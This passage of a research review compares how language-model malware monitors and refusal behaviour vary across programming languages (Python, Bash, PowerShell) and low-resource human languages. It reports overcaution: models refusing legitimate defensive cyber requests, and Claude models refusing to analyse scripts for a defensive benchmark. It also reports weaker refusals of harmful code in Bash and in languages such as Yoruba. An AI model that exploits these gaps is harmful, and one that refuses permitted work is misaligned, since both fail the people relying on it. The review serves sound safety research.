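1. GPT-4.1 described each operation in the collected code, and three experts merged the descriptions into 327 types of action, such as reading a file or sending data over the network.
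2. GPT-4.1 turned each piece of code into a sequence of these actions. Two programs that fetch a web page with different libraries get the same action.
3. A search algorithm looked for series of actions that occur only in malicious code or only in benign code. Other actions can come in between.
4. The researchers reduced more than 116,000 such patterns to 304. Of these, 86 occur only in malicious code, 192 occur only in benign code, and 26 occur in both.

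If a new package matches a one-sided pattern, that match determines the verdict. In unclear cases, GPT-4.1 classifies the package after comparing its code with similar benign and malicious examples.

For a hypothetical program that reads a saved password and sends it to an outside server, PyGuard would record "read stored password, send data" whether the program was in Python or JavaScript. This record keeps the actions and their order but omits the syntax and the names of functions and libraries. PyGuard should therefore depend less on the surface cues that may have misled the C-trained detector in other languages.

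Guo and colleagues tested PyGuard on 1,762 npm packages without changing the Python patterns. The table compares it with GPT-4.1 working alone.

| Packages | Monitor | Accuracy | False alarms | Malicious packages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,757 Python | GPT-4.1 alone | 96.72% | 115 | 34 |
| 4,757 Python | PyGuard | 99.50% | 2 | 19 |
| 1,762 JavaScript | GPT-4.1 alone | 96.71% | 15 | 43 |
| 1,762 JavaScript | PyGuard | 98.07% | 14 | 20 |

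PyGuard scored 98.07% in JavaScript, beating the 94.10% of GuardDog, a popular tool with rules written for JavaScript. But GPT-4.1 alone reached 96.71%, so most of PyGuard's ability to judge JavaScript came from the model. Adding the Python patterns removed 86% of GPT-4.1's errors in Python and 41% in JavaScript.

The patterns nearly eliminated false alarms in Python, whereas in JavaScript they halved the number of missed malicious packages and left false alarms almost unchanged. This may be because malicious packages do similar things in both languages, while ordinary packages follow the conventions of their own language. Guo and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to npm's installation scripts, which the Python patterns don't cover. But GPT-4.1 raised few false alarms in JavaScript even without the patterns, so there was less room to improve.

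The comparison may understate the value of the patterns, because the malicious npm packages came from a public collection that GPT-4.1 may have seen in training. On Python packages newer than GPT-4.1's training data, the model's accuracy without the patterns fell to 87.46%, while PyGuard's was 97.37%.

In a three-month trial, PyGuard flagged 233 of 8,249 new PyPI packages. PyPI's staff confirmed 219 of those as malicious and removed them. About 6% of the alarms were therefore false, a low rate given how few of the packages were malicious.

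Moving the method to Batch or Bash would be harder than moving it to JavaScript. The model would first have to translate the script into actions correctly. Many lines in a shell script would also become the same action, "run a command", although the important part is which command they run. PyGuard's list of actions would need much finer distinctions.

### Five languages with MalTotal

*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) simplifies code differently, keeping it in its original language but discarding most of it. It starts from a list of 2,147 sensitive functions built into Python, JavaScript, Go, Java and PHP. These functions run other code, use the network, handle files, read private data or perform encryption. It also uses a language model to look for more such functions in a project's outside libraries.

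Semgrep finds where a project calls these functions. MalTotal then builds a graph of how parts of the code depend on each other and traces backwards from each sensitive call to collect the code that affects it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies the resulting short extract, called a slice, as malicious or not.

PyGuard removes the syntax and keeps the order of actions. MalTotal removes code unrelated to a sensitive call but leaves the syntax of the rest intact, so it relies more than PyGuard on a language model to interpret each language.

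The table shows how MalTotal performed. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Language | Malicious projects | Benign projects | Missed | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 | 3,256 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 0.963 |
| JavaScript | 3,438 | 6,107 | 11.1% | 3.6% | 0.910 |
| PHP | 143 | 143 | 9.8% | 1.4% | 0.942 |
| Go | 80 | 80 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.915 |
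| Java | 75 | 75 | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.923 |

In every language, MalTotal does far better than a detector that flags everything. The two older rule-based tools that cover Go, Java and PHP had F1 scores between 0.275 and 0.564. JavaScript has the lowest F1 even though it is one of the most common languages, so the scores don't follow a language's popularity.

The differences between languages are uncertain. MalTotal missed 10 of the 80 malicious Go projects, and its true miss rate for Go could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. The samples also come from different sources. The Python and JavaScript samples are published packages, whereas the malicious projects in the other three languages are GitHub repositories that an earlier study identified. Zhao and colleagues compared these repositories with popular benign ones, which may differ from malware in ways unrelated to intent, such as how tidy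 the code is.

Slicing did more to reduce the amount of text the model had to read than to improve accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 read whole files instead, F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the language. On a sample of 2,168 repositories, slicing and the earlier filtering together cut the text by 94%. As with PyGuard, the method works across languages mostly because the model can already read them.

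Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with the newer Gemini 3 Pro lowered F1 in all five languages, mainly because Gemini produced more false alarms. In Python, precision fell from 95.7% to 86.9%.

Zhao and colleagues then ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories that another project had selected because their popularity looked suspicious. It flagged 1,553. Reviewers judged 502 of these to be false alarms and set aside another 487 that were openly presented as security research or testing tools. The remaining 564 were malicious and previously unknown. About a third of the alarms were false, compared with 2–7% in the benchmark, where malicious code was much more common.

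Most of the false alarms came from harmless programs that resemble malware, such as remote administration tools and system monitors that run shell commands. Many ordinary Batch, Bash and PowerShell scripts do the same kind of work, so a monitor built this way could raise many more false alarms on a company's maintenance scripts than on its applications.

MalTotal needs a list of sensitive functions and suitable parsing tools for each new language, although Zhao and colleagues call it language-agnostic. Semgrep, for example, can't parse PowerShell, Batch or Haskell. Gaps in coverage also matter for projects that mix languages. Five of the 19 malicious Python packages that PyGuard missed kept the harmful code in non-Python files, which PyGuard doesn't analyze.

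### Shell scripts, Perl, PowerShell and VBScript

*SCORE* (Erdemir, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an older study from Amazon Web Services, trained a small neural network on malicious and benign scripts in Bash, Python and Perl, a language much less common in malware datasets. Like the detector in *Verify Before You Fix*, the network takes as input syntax trees that use the same labels for equivalent parts of every language. Each label stays attached to the original text, so the input also keeps the details specific to each language.

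The best version caught 98.1% of the malicious scripts and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the benign ones. A network that read only the raw text caught 94.4% at almost the same false positive rate, so the common grammar and the better network together added 3.7 percentage points.

These results don't show how well SCORE works in Perl. The test had 4,608 Bash scripts, 2,682 Python scripts and 208 Perl scripts, half of them malicious. SCORE missed about 72 malicious scripts in total, so it could have caught anywhere from 31% of the malicious Perl scripts, if all the misses were in Perl, to 100%, if none were. Both extremes are unlikely. Similarly, there appear to be no published results by programming language for monitors that watch the code AI agents write.

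*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing what it does, can make a model less or more accurate at detecting vulnerabilities, depending on which surface cues the obfuscation alters.

*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) gives newer results for PowerShell and for VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. Models had to search 634 scripts already known to be malicious for traces that help defenders find related attacks, such as web addresses and the names of files that the scripts create. They weren't asked whether the scripts were malicious. A model that can't find these traces probably doesn't follow the script well, although it might still recognize the script as malicious.

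The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the 251 scripts collected in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | JavaScript | PowerShell | VBScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 54.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.5 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 44.0 | 28.7 |

Nine of the ten models tested scored lowest on VBScript. This could reflect scarce training data, but the VBScript samples were also harder. Half of their web addresses could be worked out only by following the particular script's logic, compared with 41% in JavaScript and 22% in PowerShell. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra found 92% of the traces in plain view and 35% of those that required following the script's logic.

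GPT-5.6 Terra found a slightly larger share of the traces in PowerShell than in JavaScript (59% against 57%), but only 55% of its PowerShell answers were correct, against 76% for JavaScript. Malicious PowerShell scripts often use legitimate services such as GitHub and Dropbox, and listing such a service's domain as the attacker's counts as an error in the benchmark. The model may therefore have read PowerShell about as well as JavaScript but had more trouble separating harmless details from harmful ones.

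Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on JavaScript alone and gave it tools for decoding text. Its precision over the whole benchmark rose from 31% to 48%. About three-quarters of the test scripts are in JavaScript, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the training helped in PowerShell or VBScript.

Kim and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 out of the results because another safeguard made both models refuse to analyze the scripts, even though the task was defensive.

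## Refusing harmful requests in Python and in Bash

Whether a model refuses a harmful request could also depend on the programming language. In the most direct test of this, *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI agents were usually less likely to refuse to run risky code in Bash than in Python. This may be because the agents knew Bash less well, but the Python version of a task could also look much more dangerous than the Bash version. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026.

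### How models learn to refuse

According to *LSR* (2026), developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on a curated set of harmful and harmless requests, then rewarding it for answers that people prefer. The model has to learn from these examples which requests to refuse, and it can refuse too few or too many. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations found both problems.

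A programming language can appear in the request, in code the user supplies, or in the code the model has to write. An English request for a program that steals passwords is clearly harmful whether the program is to be in Python or Bash. But if the user supplies a finished script and asks an agent to run it, the model has to read the script to notice the danger, so it could be less likely to refuse if it understands the language poorly. The language the model has to write in mostly affects its ability to produce a working program, rather than its willingness to refuse.

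*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to refuse malicious requests and to write secure code. The first stage used written examples of analyzing what the user wants, going through the relevant safety rules, and then helping or refusing. The second stage used reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks.

The secure-coding half of this training depends more on the programming language than the half that covers malicious requests. To check whether code was secure, Liu and colleagues used Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python, and they limited the secure-coding part to Python. They had a model translate flawed code from C, C++ and other languages into Python, but CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in only 3% of the 58,000 translations. For malicious requests, another language model compared each answer with a written list of prohibited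 kinds of help. This method needs no analyzer, so it could in principle work for Bash or Haskell if the judging model can interpret those languages well enough.

The rewards for secure coding also affected how often the model refused. A secure program earned 1 point and a vulnerable one earned 0. The model discovered that writing no code was always "secure", so Liu and colleagues gave refusals 0.8 points, less than a secure program but more than a vulnerable one. Training then compares several answers to the same request and reinforces each one according to its advantage:

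advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives four answers to a harmless request, and one of them is a refusal. If the other three are secure programs, the average reward is 0.95 and the refusal's advantage is about −1.7, so the model learns to refuse less. If the other three are vulnerable programs, the average reward is 0.2 and the refusal's advantage is about +1.7, so the model learns to refuse more.

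If the model writes a language badly, many of its answers would be vulnerable, and the same reward could teach it to refuse ordinary requests. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would see this as an improvement. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by including basic security questions that the model should answer, and they report that wrongful refusals fell overall.

### RedCode's comparison

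RedCode's main test gives an agent a risky task and checks whether the agent carries it out. Guo and colleagues defined 25 scenarios, such as deleting important system files, and wrote 30 Python cases for each, or 750 in all. GPT-4 then translated the cases from 20 of the scenarios into Bash, which added 600 more. The researchers repaired faulty translations by hand until each one ran and produced the unsafe result. They also rewrote every case as a short summary and as a detailed description in English, which brought the total to 4,050 tests.

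The agents worked on an isolated Linux system. After each case, a script checked for signs of a refusal and for the harm itself, such as a deleted file. If it found neither, the case counted as a failure.

The table shows the Python test results, in percent, for an agent running on GPT-3.5. The failures are calculated from the other two columns.

| Form of the task | Refused | Failed | Carried out |
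|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 19.1 | 1.6 | 79.3 |
| Short summary in English | 10.0 | 20.9 | 69.1 |
| Detailed description in English | 5.3 | 6.3 | 88.4 |

The agent refused fewer tasks when given short summaries than when given finished code, but it also completed fewer because it had to write the program itself and often failed. Counting only completed tasks would therefore make the agent seem more careful with the summaries.

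Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents built on three frameworks, which are programs that let a model run code and see the results. They tested both Python and Bash in only one framework, ReAct, with 12 models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Within the same scenario, agents usually refused Bash code less often than Python code. For the GPT-4 agent, the gap appeared in almost every form of the task, including the English versions.

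The 600 cases come from 20 shared scenarios, and the 30 cases in each scenario are variations on a single original. The result is therefore less certain than it would be with 600 independent cases.

### Why agents might refuse less in Bash

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Agents may assess the Python tasks as more complex or risky, or they may be more proficient in Python and therefore more cautious with it.

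If familiarity were the main reason for weaker refusals in Bash, refusals would probably weaken further in languages that models know less well. But in Apostu and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3, a model of that period, distinguished malicious scripts from benign ones about as well in Bash as in Python. Familiarity may still play a part, especially in the smaller models, because recognizing malware is a different task from declining to run a risky command.

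One of the published examples supports the idea that the Python tasks looked riskier. In both languages, a function presented as a safe calculator runs whatever text it receives, and the result is a list of the files in a folder. Only the Python version looks much like an attack, because it hides a system command inside what should be a sum, while the Bash version contains an ordinary command for listing files. An agent running on GPT-3.5 refused the Python version as a security risk but ran the Bash one. GPT-4 had added a comment to the Bash version calling one line intentionally incorrect, which could also have affected the agent's decision.

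This is a general problem with translated tests. Guo and colleagues made sure that both versions did the same thing, but not that they looked equally suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of requests that contained vocabulary associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without it, although all the requests were legitimate. If the names and commands in a script have a similar effect, translation could change the refusal rate without changing the danger.

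The five scenarios without a Bash version could distort a comparison of overall averages. One, in which the code gives a remote user control of the computer, had a very high refusal rate. Another, about predictable encryption keys, had the lowest of all. Suppose an agent refuses 20% of the cases in the 20 shared scenarios in both languages, and 50% of the Python cases in the other five. It would refuse 26% overall in Python and 20% in Bash, even though it treats the two languages identically. Comparing the languages within each scenario avoids this problem, and Guo and colleagues also found lower refusal rates in Bash that way.

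Using a single framework makes the comparison fairer, because each model worked under the same conditions in both languages. But the result may not apply to other frameworks. Of the three frameworks, only ReAct's instructions mention refusal, which they list as an action the agent can choose.

The scripts also detected refusals partly by searching for set phrases, including apologies. They could therefore count an agent that apologized for failed code as refusing, which would inflate the refusal rate in whichever language caused more failures.

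RedCode's main test contains no harmless tasks, so it can't show whether agents were better at spotting danger in Python or just more reluctant to run Python code. In nine of the 25 scenarios, the code has a technical flaw, such as a missing default case, and refusing to run it isn't always the right response. Agents generally refused such code less often than code that directly affected the system, for example by deleting files.

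The GPT-3.5 agent missed some dangers in Python through lack of attention. When told to watch for risks, it refused 36% of the Python code instead of 19%, though it still carried out 62%. The researchers tested this only in Python. If the same instruction closed the gap in Bash, a lack of knowledge would be an unlikely cause of that gap.

Fine-tuning might also weaken refusals. In one framework, two models fine-tuned for agent work had the lowest refusal rates, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning weakened their safeguards. The comparison is loose because the other models differed from these two in more than fine-tuning. But the possibility matters for low-resource languages, since developers often fine-tune models to write them better. It would be sensible to measure refusals again afterwards.

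### What a refusal rate measures

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public collections of malicious coding requests in May 2026, including RedCode. The table gives some of its refusal rates, along with Guo and colleagues' figures from a separate part of RedCode made up of requests for malicious software.

| Collection | What the model should refuse to do | Share refused |
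|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | Follow harmful instructions, about a quarter of them for code | Nearly 100% for several chat models |
| RMCBench (2024) | Write malicious code from a description | 40.4%, average of 11 models |
| RMCBench (2024) | Work on malicious code that the user supplies | 11.5%, average of 11 models |
| RedCode (2024) | Write malicious Python functions | 19.4% for GPT-4o, 99% for Claude Opus |
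| MalwareBench (2025) | Write malicious code from a description | 60.9%, average of 29 models |
| CIRCLE (2025) | Run code that exhausts a computer's processor, memory or disk | 0.5% for GPT-4.1, 7.1% for o4-mini |

These rates can't be compared directly because the requests were for very different things. GPT-4.1's 0.5%, for example, doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the average model in RMCBench. The collections also range from about 100 to 12,662 requests and differ in how they determine what counts as a refusal. None reports a standard statistic for how well judges agreed on those decisions.

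The same model can refuse the same requests at very different rates. In RedCode, GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of the requests for malicious Python functions when it answered directly, but only 30.6% when it worked as an agent that could test and revise its code. Researchers who tested Python in a chat and Bash in an agent could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the language.

RMCBench suggests that models refuse less often when the user supplies code, but the GPT-3.5 agent in RedCode refused more often when it received code than when it received English. The task in RMCBench was to work on existing malicious code, while the task in RedCode was to run a finished program. Code in a request therefore does not consistently make refusal more or less likely.

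#### Explanations and programs

Some collections mix requests for harmful programs with requests for harmful explanations, such as how a type of malware works. Young and Moody report that 13 models specialized for coding refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. This is worrying because a working program can do harm immediately, while an explanation still has to be put into practice.

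The figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, so other researchers can't yet check them. RedCode offers some indirect support. Most of the models it tested refused few requests for malicious functions, although in earlier tests models had generally refused requests for malware made in ordinary language. Guo and colleagues suggest that safety training covers requests written as code less thoroughly. If so, models may be less likely to refuse when a request moves from conversation to programming in any language, and the further change from Python to Bash may matter less.

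The mix of requests can change a refusal rate considerably. AdvBench has 520 requests, of which 129 ask for executable code. A model that refuses half of all requests for harmful code and 95% of other harmful requests would refuse about 84% of AdvBench, but only 50% of a collection containing only requests for code. If that second collection were in Bash, the model would seem to have a serious weakness in that language.

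*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combined 6,675 requests from eight collections and used five language models to separate requests for code from requests for knowledge. By majority vote, 4,748 asked for code and 1,923 for knowledge. At least four of the five models agreed on 95% of the requests. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes an earlier version that used five other models. The two panels gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 requests they had in common.

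The distinction seems reliable because language models agree on it, although people might not. The bank classifies requests but doesn't measure how models respond to them.

Measuring agreement has a complication of its own. The usual statistic, kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In four of the eight collections, more than 99% of the requests are for code. If two judges each answered "code" at random 99% of the time, they would agree on 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%, of the requests. Judges who agreed on 98% would therefore have a kappa of about zero. The same would happen with refusals if a model refused almost everything, so researchers should report the plain rate of agreement alongside kappa.

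#### Which languages the collections cover

The review's comparison table lists how each collection was built, what form its requests take and which models were tested, but not the programming language. RedCode compares Python and Bash only when agents run code or carry out a described task. Its requests for malicious software are all in Python. The requests in RMCBench that start from a description cover nine languages, and a later collection, JAWS-Bench, reuses them to test agents. The agents accepted 61% of these requests on average, but that average doesn't show whether they refused less often in some languages than in others.

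Young and Moody found that hardware attacks and firmware exploits are among the poorly covered categories. Refusals of harmful requests in Verilog and VHDL have therefore probably been studied even less than refusals in Bash.

A cleaner comparison would use the same English requests, harmful and harmless, and change only the name of the programming language. This would separate the language's effect on refusals from the differences that translating code introduces. Researchers have made similar comparisons between human languages, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in the less common ones.

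## What safety studies in human languages add

Researchers have compared refusals across human languages far more often than across programming languages. They generally find that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource human languages, which have little training text, than in English. In the newest results, the gap in how well models handle such requests ranges from two points for a leading 2026 model to more than 40 for a small older one, and further training can close much of it. These findings are a good reason to test refusals in Bash or PowerShell, but not a basis for predicting the results, because a request in Swahili and a script in Bash differ in ways that could affect refusal.

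### Literal and localized requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines whether safety training done mainly in English reaches Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English collection of requests that a model should decline. They then rewrote these literal versions with the idioms and settings of their own communities, keeping the harmful purpose. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model has trouble with the language itself or with unfamiliar cultural references.

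Instead of counting refusals, they looked inside the models. Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers. On average, the lists for harmful English requests differ from those for safe ones in a consistent direction, which earlier research had linked to refusal. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of this difference remained in another language, such as Twi:

*r*(English) = average for harmful English requests − average for safe English requests

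*r*(Twi) = average for harmful Twi requests − average for safe Twi requests

signal retained = 100% × (*r*(Twi) · *r*(English)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

The table gives the percentage of the English shift in the refusal direction that is retained in one middle layer, for literal and then localized requests. At 100%, harmful requests in Twi would move the model as far in that direction as harmful requests in English do. A negative value means they move it the other way.

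| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Llama | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%, and native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. The literal and localized versions differed by at most about three points, so nearly all of the loss comes from the change of language.

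A weak signal doesn't prove that a model will comply. The models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1%, but the results table has no English row for comparison, and a model can refuse in other words. The direction could also partly reflect other differences between the safe and harmful requests, such as their topics. All the models were small (seven or eight billion parameters). They also split Amharic into many fragments, which probably distorted the measurements. Still, lack of understanding can't explain every failure, since Mistral complied with one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili.

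### Refusing, understanding and doing harm

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and understanding separately. They gave six older models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored about 120 answers per model in each language. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

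| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Qwen3 refused almost no requests in Yoruba, yet it gave fewer harmful answers than in English because it understood so little. This is a real example of the problem with the hypothetical model that refused fewer requests in a low-resource programming language but also wrote fewer working programs. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests and gave more than twice as many harmful answers as it did in English.

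The scores for understanding are also flawed. Reviewers judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English requests, a smaller share than in Yoruba. It refused another 47%, so the reviewers may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ten African languages. It used requests built around local situations, usually two harmless and two harmful ones for each, so that the purpose changed while the setting stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 0 to 100.

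| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The grader comes from the same company as the top model and may favour it, but the difference between Luna and Llama is too large for that to explain. Azime and colleagues also found many answers that gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete. Simply counting these as refusals could make a model look safer than it is.

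A model can also recognize harmful requests without handling them well. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, had an F1 of 0.906 at sorting requests into safe and unsafe, but its answers scored only 55.1 for safety. Similarly, a model might recognize malicious scripts but still handle requests for them badly.

### Three defences

#### Training refusal in many languages

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse in more languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop refusing. Each training example paired a harmful request with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer in six less common European languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak,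 Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Training languages | Training examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

English training alone removed most of the harmful answers. For the larger model, training on all twelve languages removed most of the rest. This training set was also 12 times as large, so the variety of languages may not account for all of the improvement. The smaller model did slightly worse with all twelve languages than with English alone, but English-only training also made it much more likely to answer in the wrong language, which would annoy users even when the answer was safe.

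Training in one language helped in closely related ones. After the smaller model was trained only on Czech, its rate of harmful answers was 3.9% in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, compared with 18.8% in Latvian, although it did poorly in Latvian after almost any training. The safety test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether the models began to refuse harmless ones. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

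The format of the training examples can matter too. Azime and colleagues found that adding safety labels to the examples helped one small model but made another worse, even in English.

#### Strengthening shared components

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained only a small part of each model. They identified neurons, the small units inside a model, that contribute more to refusals than to ordinary answers. They then looked for links between these neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways, and found some that appeared in both English and another language. Disabling these shared pathways in Llama 3.1 8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 31% to 53% on one set of translated requests, while disabling the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that refusals in different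 languages depend partly on the same components.

Miao and colleagues then trained Llama's English safety pathways, less than 1% of its parameters, on harmful requests and safe answers in several languages. Harmful answers in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on that test. On a harder test, MultiJail, they fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali. When the training of Gemma 2 9B omitted a language, harmful answers in that language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, averaged over five languages.

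Choosing the right pathways mattered more in Qwen3 8B than in Llama. In Llama, training the safety pathways cut the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, and training an equally small random set of pathways cut it to 9.0%. In Qwen3 8B, training the safety pathways cut the rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, but training the random set only cut it to 26.9%.

#### Matching requests by meaning

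A filter can also check requests before they reach the model. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) collected 13,811 harmful English prompts and built a filter that blocks a request in any language if its meaning is close enough to that of a stored prompt. The filter compares meanings using an embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, even across languages. The team tested the filter in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in any low-resource language.

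With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the filter caught 79–92% of harmful prompts in a collection of mostly familiar attacks, but only 3–6% in the most varied collection. It misses requests that don't resemble its examples. Translation wasn't the main problem, since the filter caught only 3.3% of harmful prompts in the varied collection even in English.

Alanova and colleagues also report a 96% reduction in successful attacks on another collection. But in a separate experiment on that collection, the filter flagged 80% of the safe English requests when it used the full set of stored prompts. It may therefore have achieved part of the reduction by blocking nearly everything, much as the C-trained detector flagged every Java program.

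### Writing code from prompts in five human languages

The human language of a prompt can also affect the quality of ordinary code. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) gave three older models 230 Python and 230 Java tasks, with descriptions in five languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, and each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests.

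| Model and programming language | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Java | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
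| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

All three models did better in Python with Chinese prompts than with English ones, but this advantage disappeared in a second set of Python tasks that required whole classes. Non-English prompts often led to more style warnings in Python, but severe warnings didn't rise consistently. Afrin and colleagues didn't test refusals or run attacks on the programs.

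The most relevant result is that the effect of the prompt's human language can depend on the programming language. On the tasks in the table, Hindi prompts barely changed Claude's pass rate in Python but halved it in Java. On the second set of Python tasks, they lowered it from 12.8% to 10.2%. Any gap in refusals between English and Hindi prompts could likewise differ between Python and Bash requests, so testing in one programming language may not be enough.

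### How far the analogy holds

None of these studies compares human languages with programming languages, so any link between the two is an inference. The main reason to expect similar results is that training data is uneven in both cases. Models have seen far more English than Twi and far more Python than PowerShell, and developers have concentrated their safety work on the common languages. Some meaning also carries over between languages in both cases. Miao and colleagues' safety training helped in human languages it did not include, and SecPI's training in Python made programs in other programming languages more secure.

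The human-language studies translate the harmful request, but a user can ask for a harmful Bash script in English. The closer parallel to those studies is a user who supplies a finished script, as in RedCode's comparison of Python and Bash.

The rules of a programming language also determine exactly what a program does. A parser can check a script's grammar, and researchers can run two versions on an isolated computer to confirm that they do the same thing, although running a script doesn't reveal its purpose. Translations between human languages have no such test. Anyanwu and colleagues used human reviewers because they consider automated judges unreliable in Yoruba and Pidgin.

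Programming languages often share English keywords, library names and symbols. A Bash script can contain familiar file names and comments in English, which give a model clues that it wouldn't have in Amharic. Safety training may therefore carry over better between practical programming languages than between human ones. These clues can also mislead a model, and they are missing from a language like Whitespace.

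The specific percentages can't be applied to programming languages. The fall in GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 47% to 1% in Yoruba doesn't show how often it would refuse in Bash, and a signal below 10% in Hausa doesn't imply a similar loss in Haskell. Models also read established programming languages much better than they read Yoruba, so their poor understanding of Yoruba can't be assumed to apply to code. The defences may not work for code either, because refusing a spoken-style request and refusing to run a script may depend on different training.

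English-only safety training can leave gaps even when a model understands the request, and this finding justifies a similar test in programming languages. The human-language studies also suggest that researchers should record refusals, understanding and actual harm separately, include harmless scripts, and test small models as well as leading ones. Following Oppong and colleagues' pairing of literal and localized requests, they could compare Bash scripts translated from Python with scripts an experienced Bash programmer would write for the same job. To test a defence, they could train a model to decline harmful scripts in Python and Bash, then measure its refusals in PowerShell.
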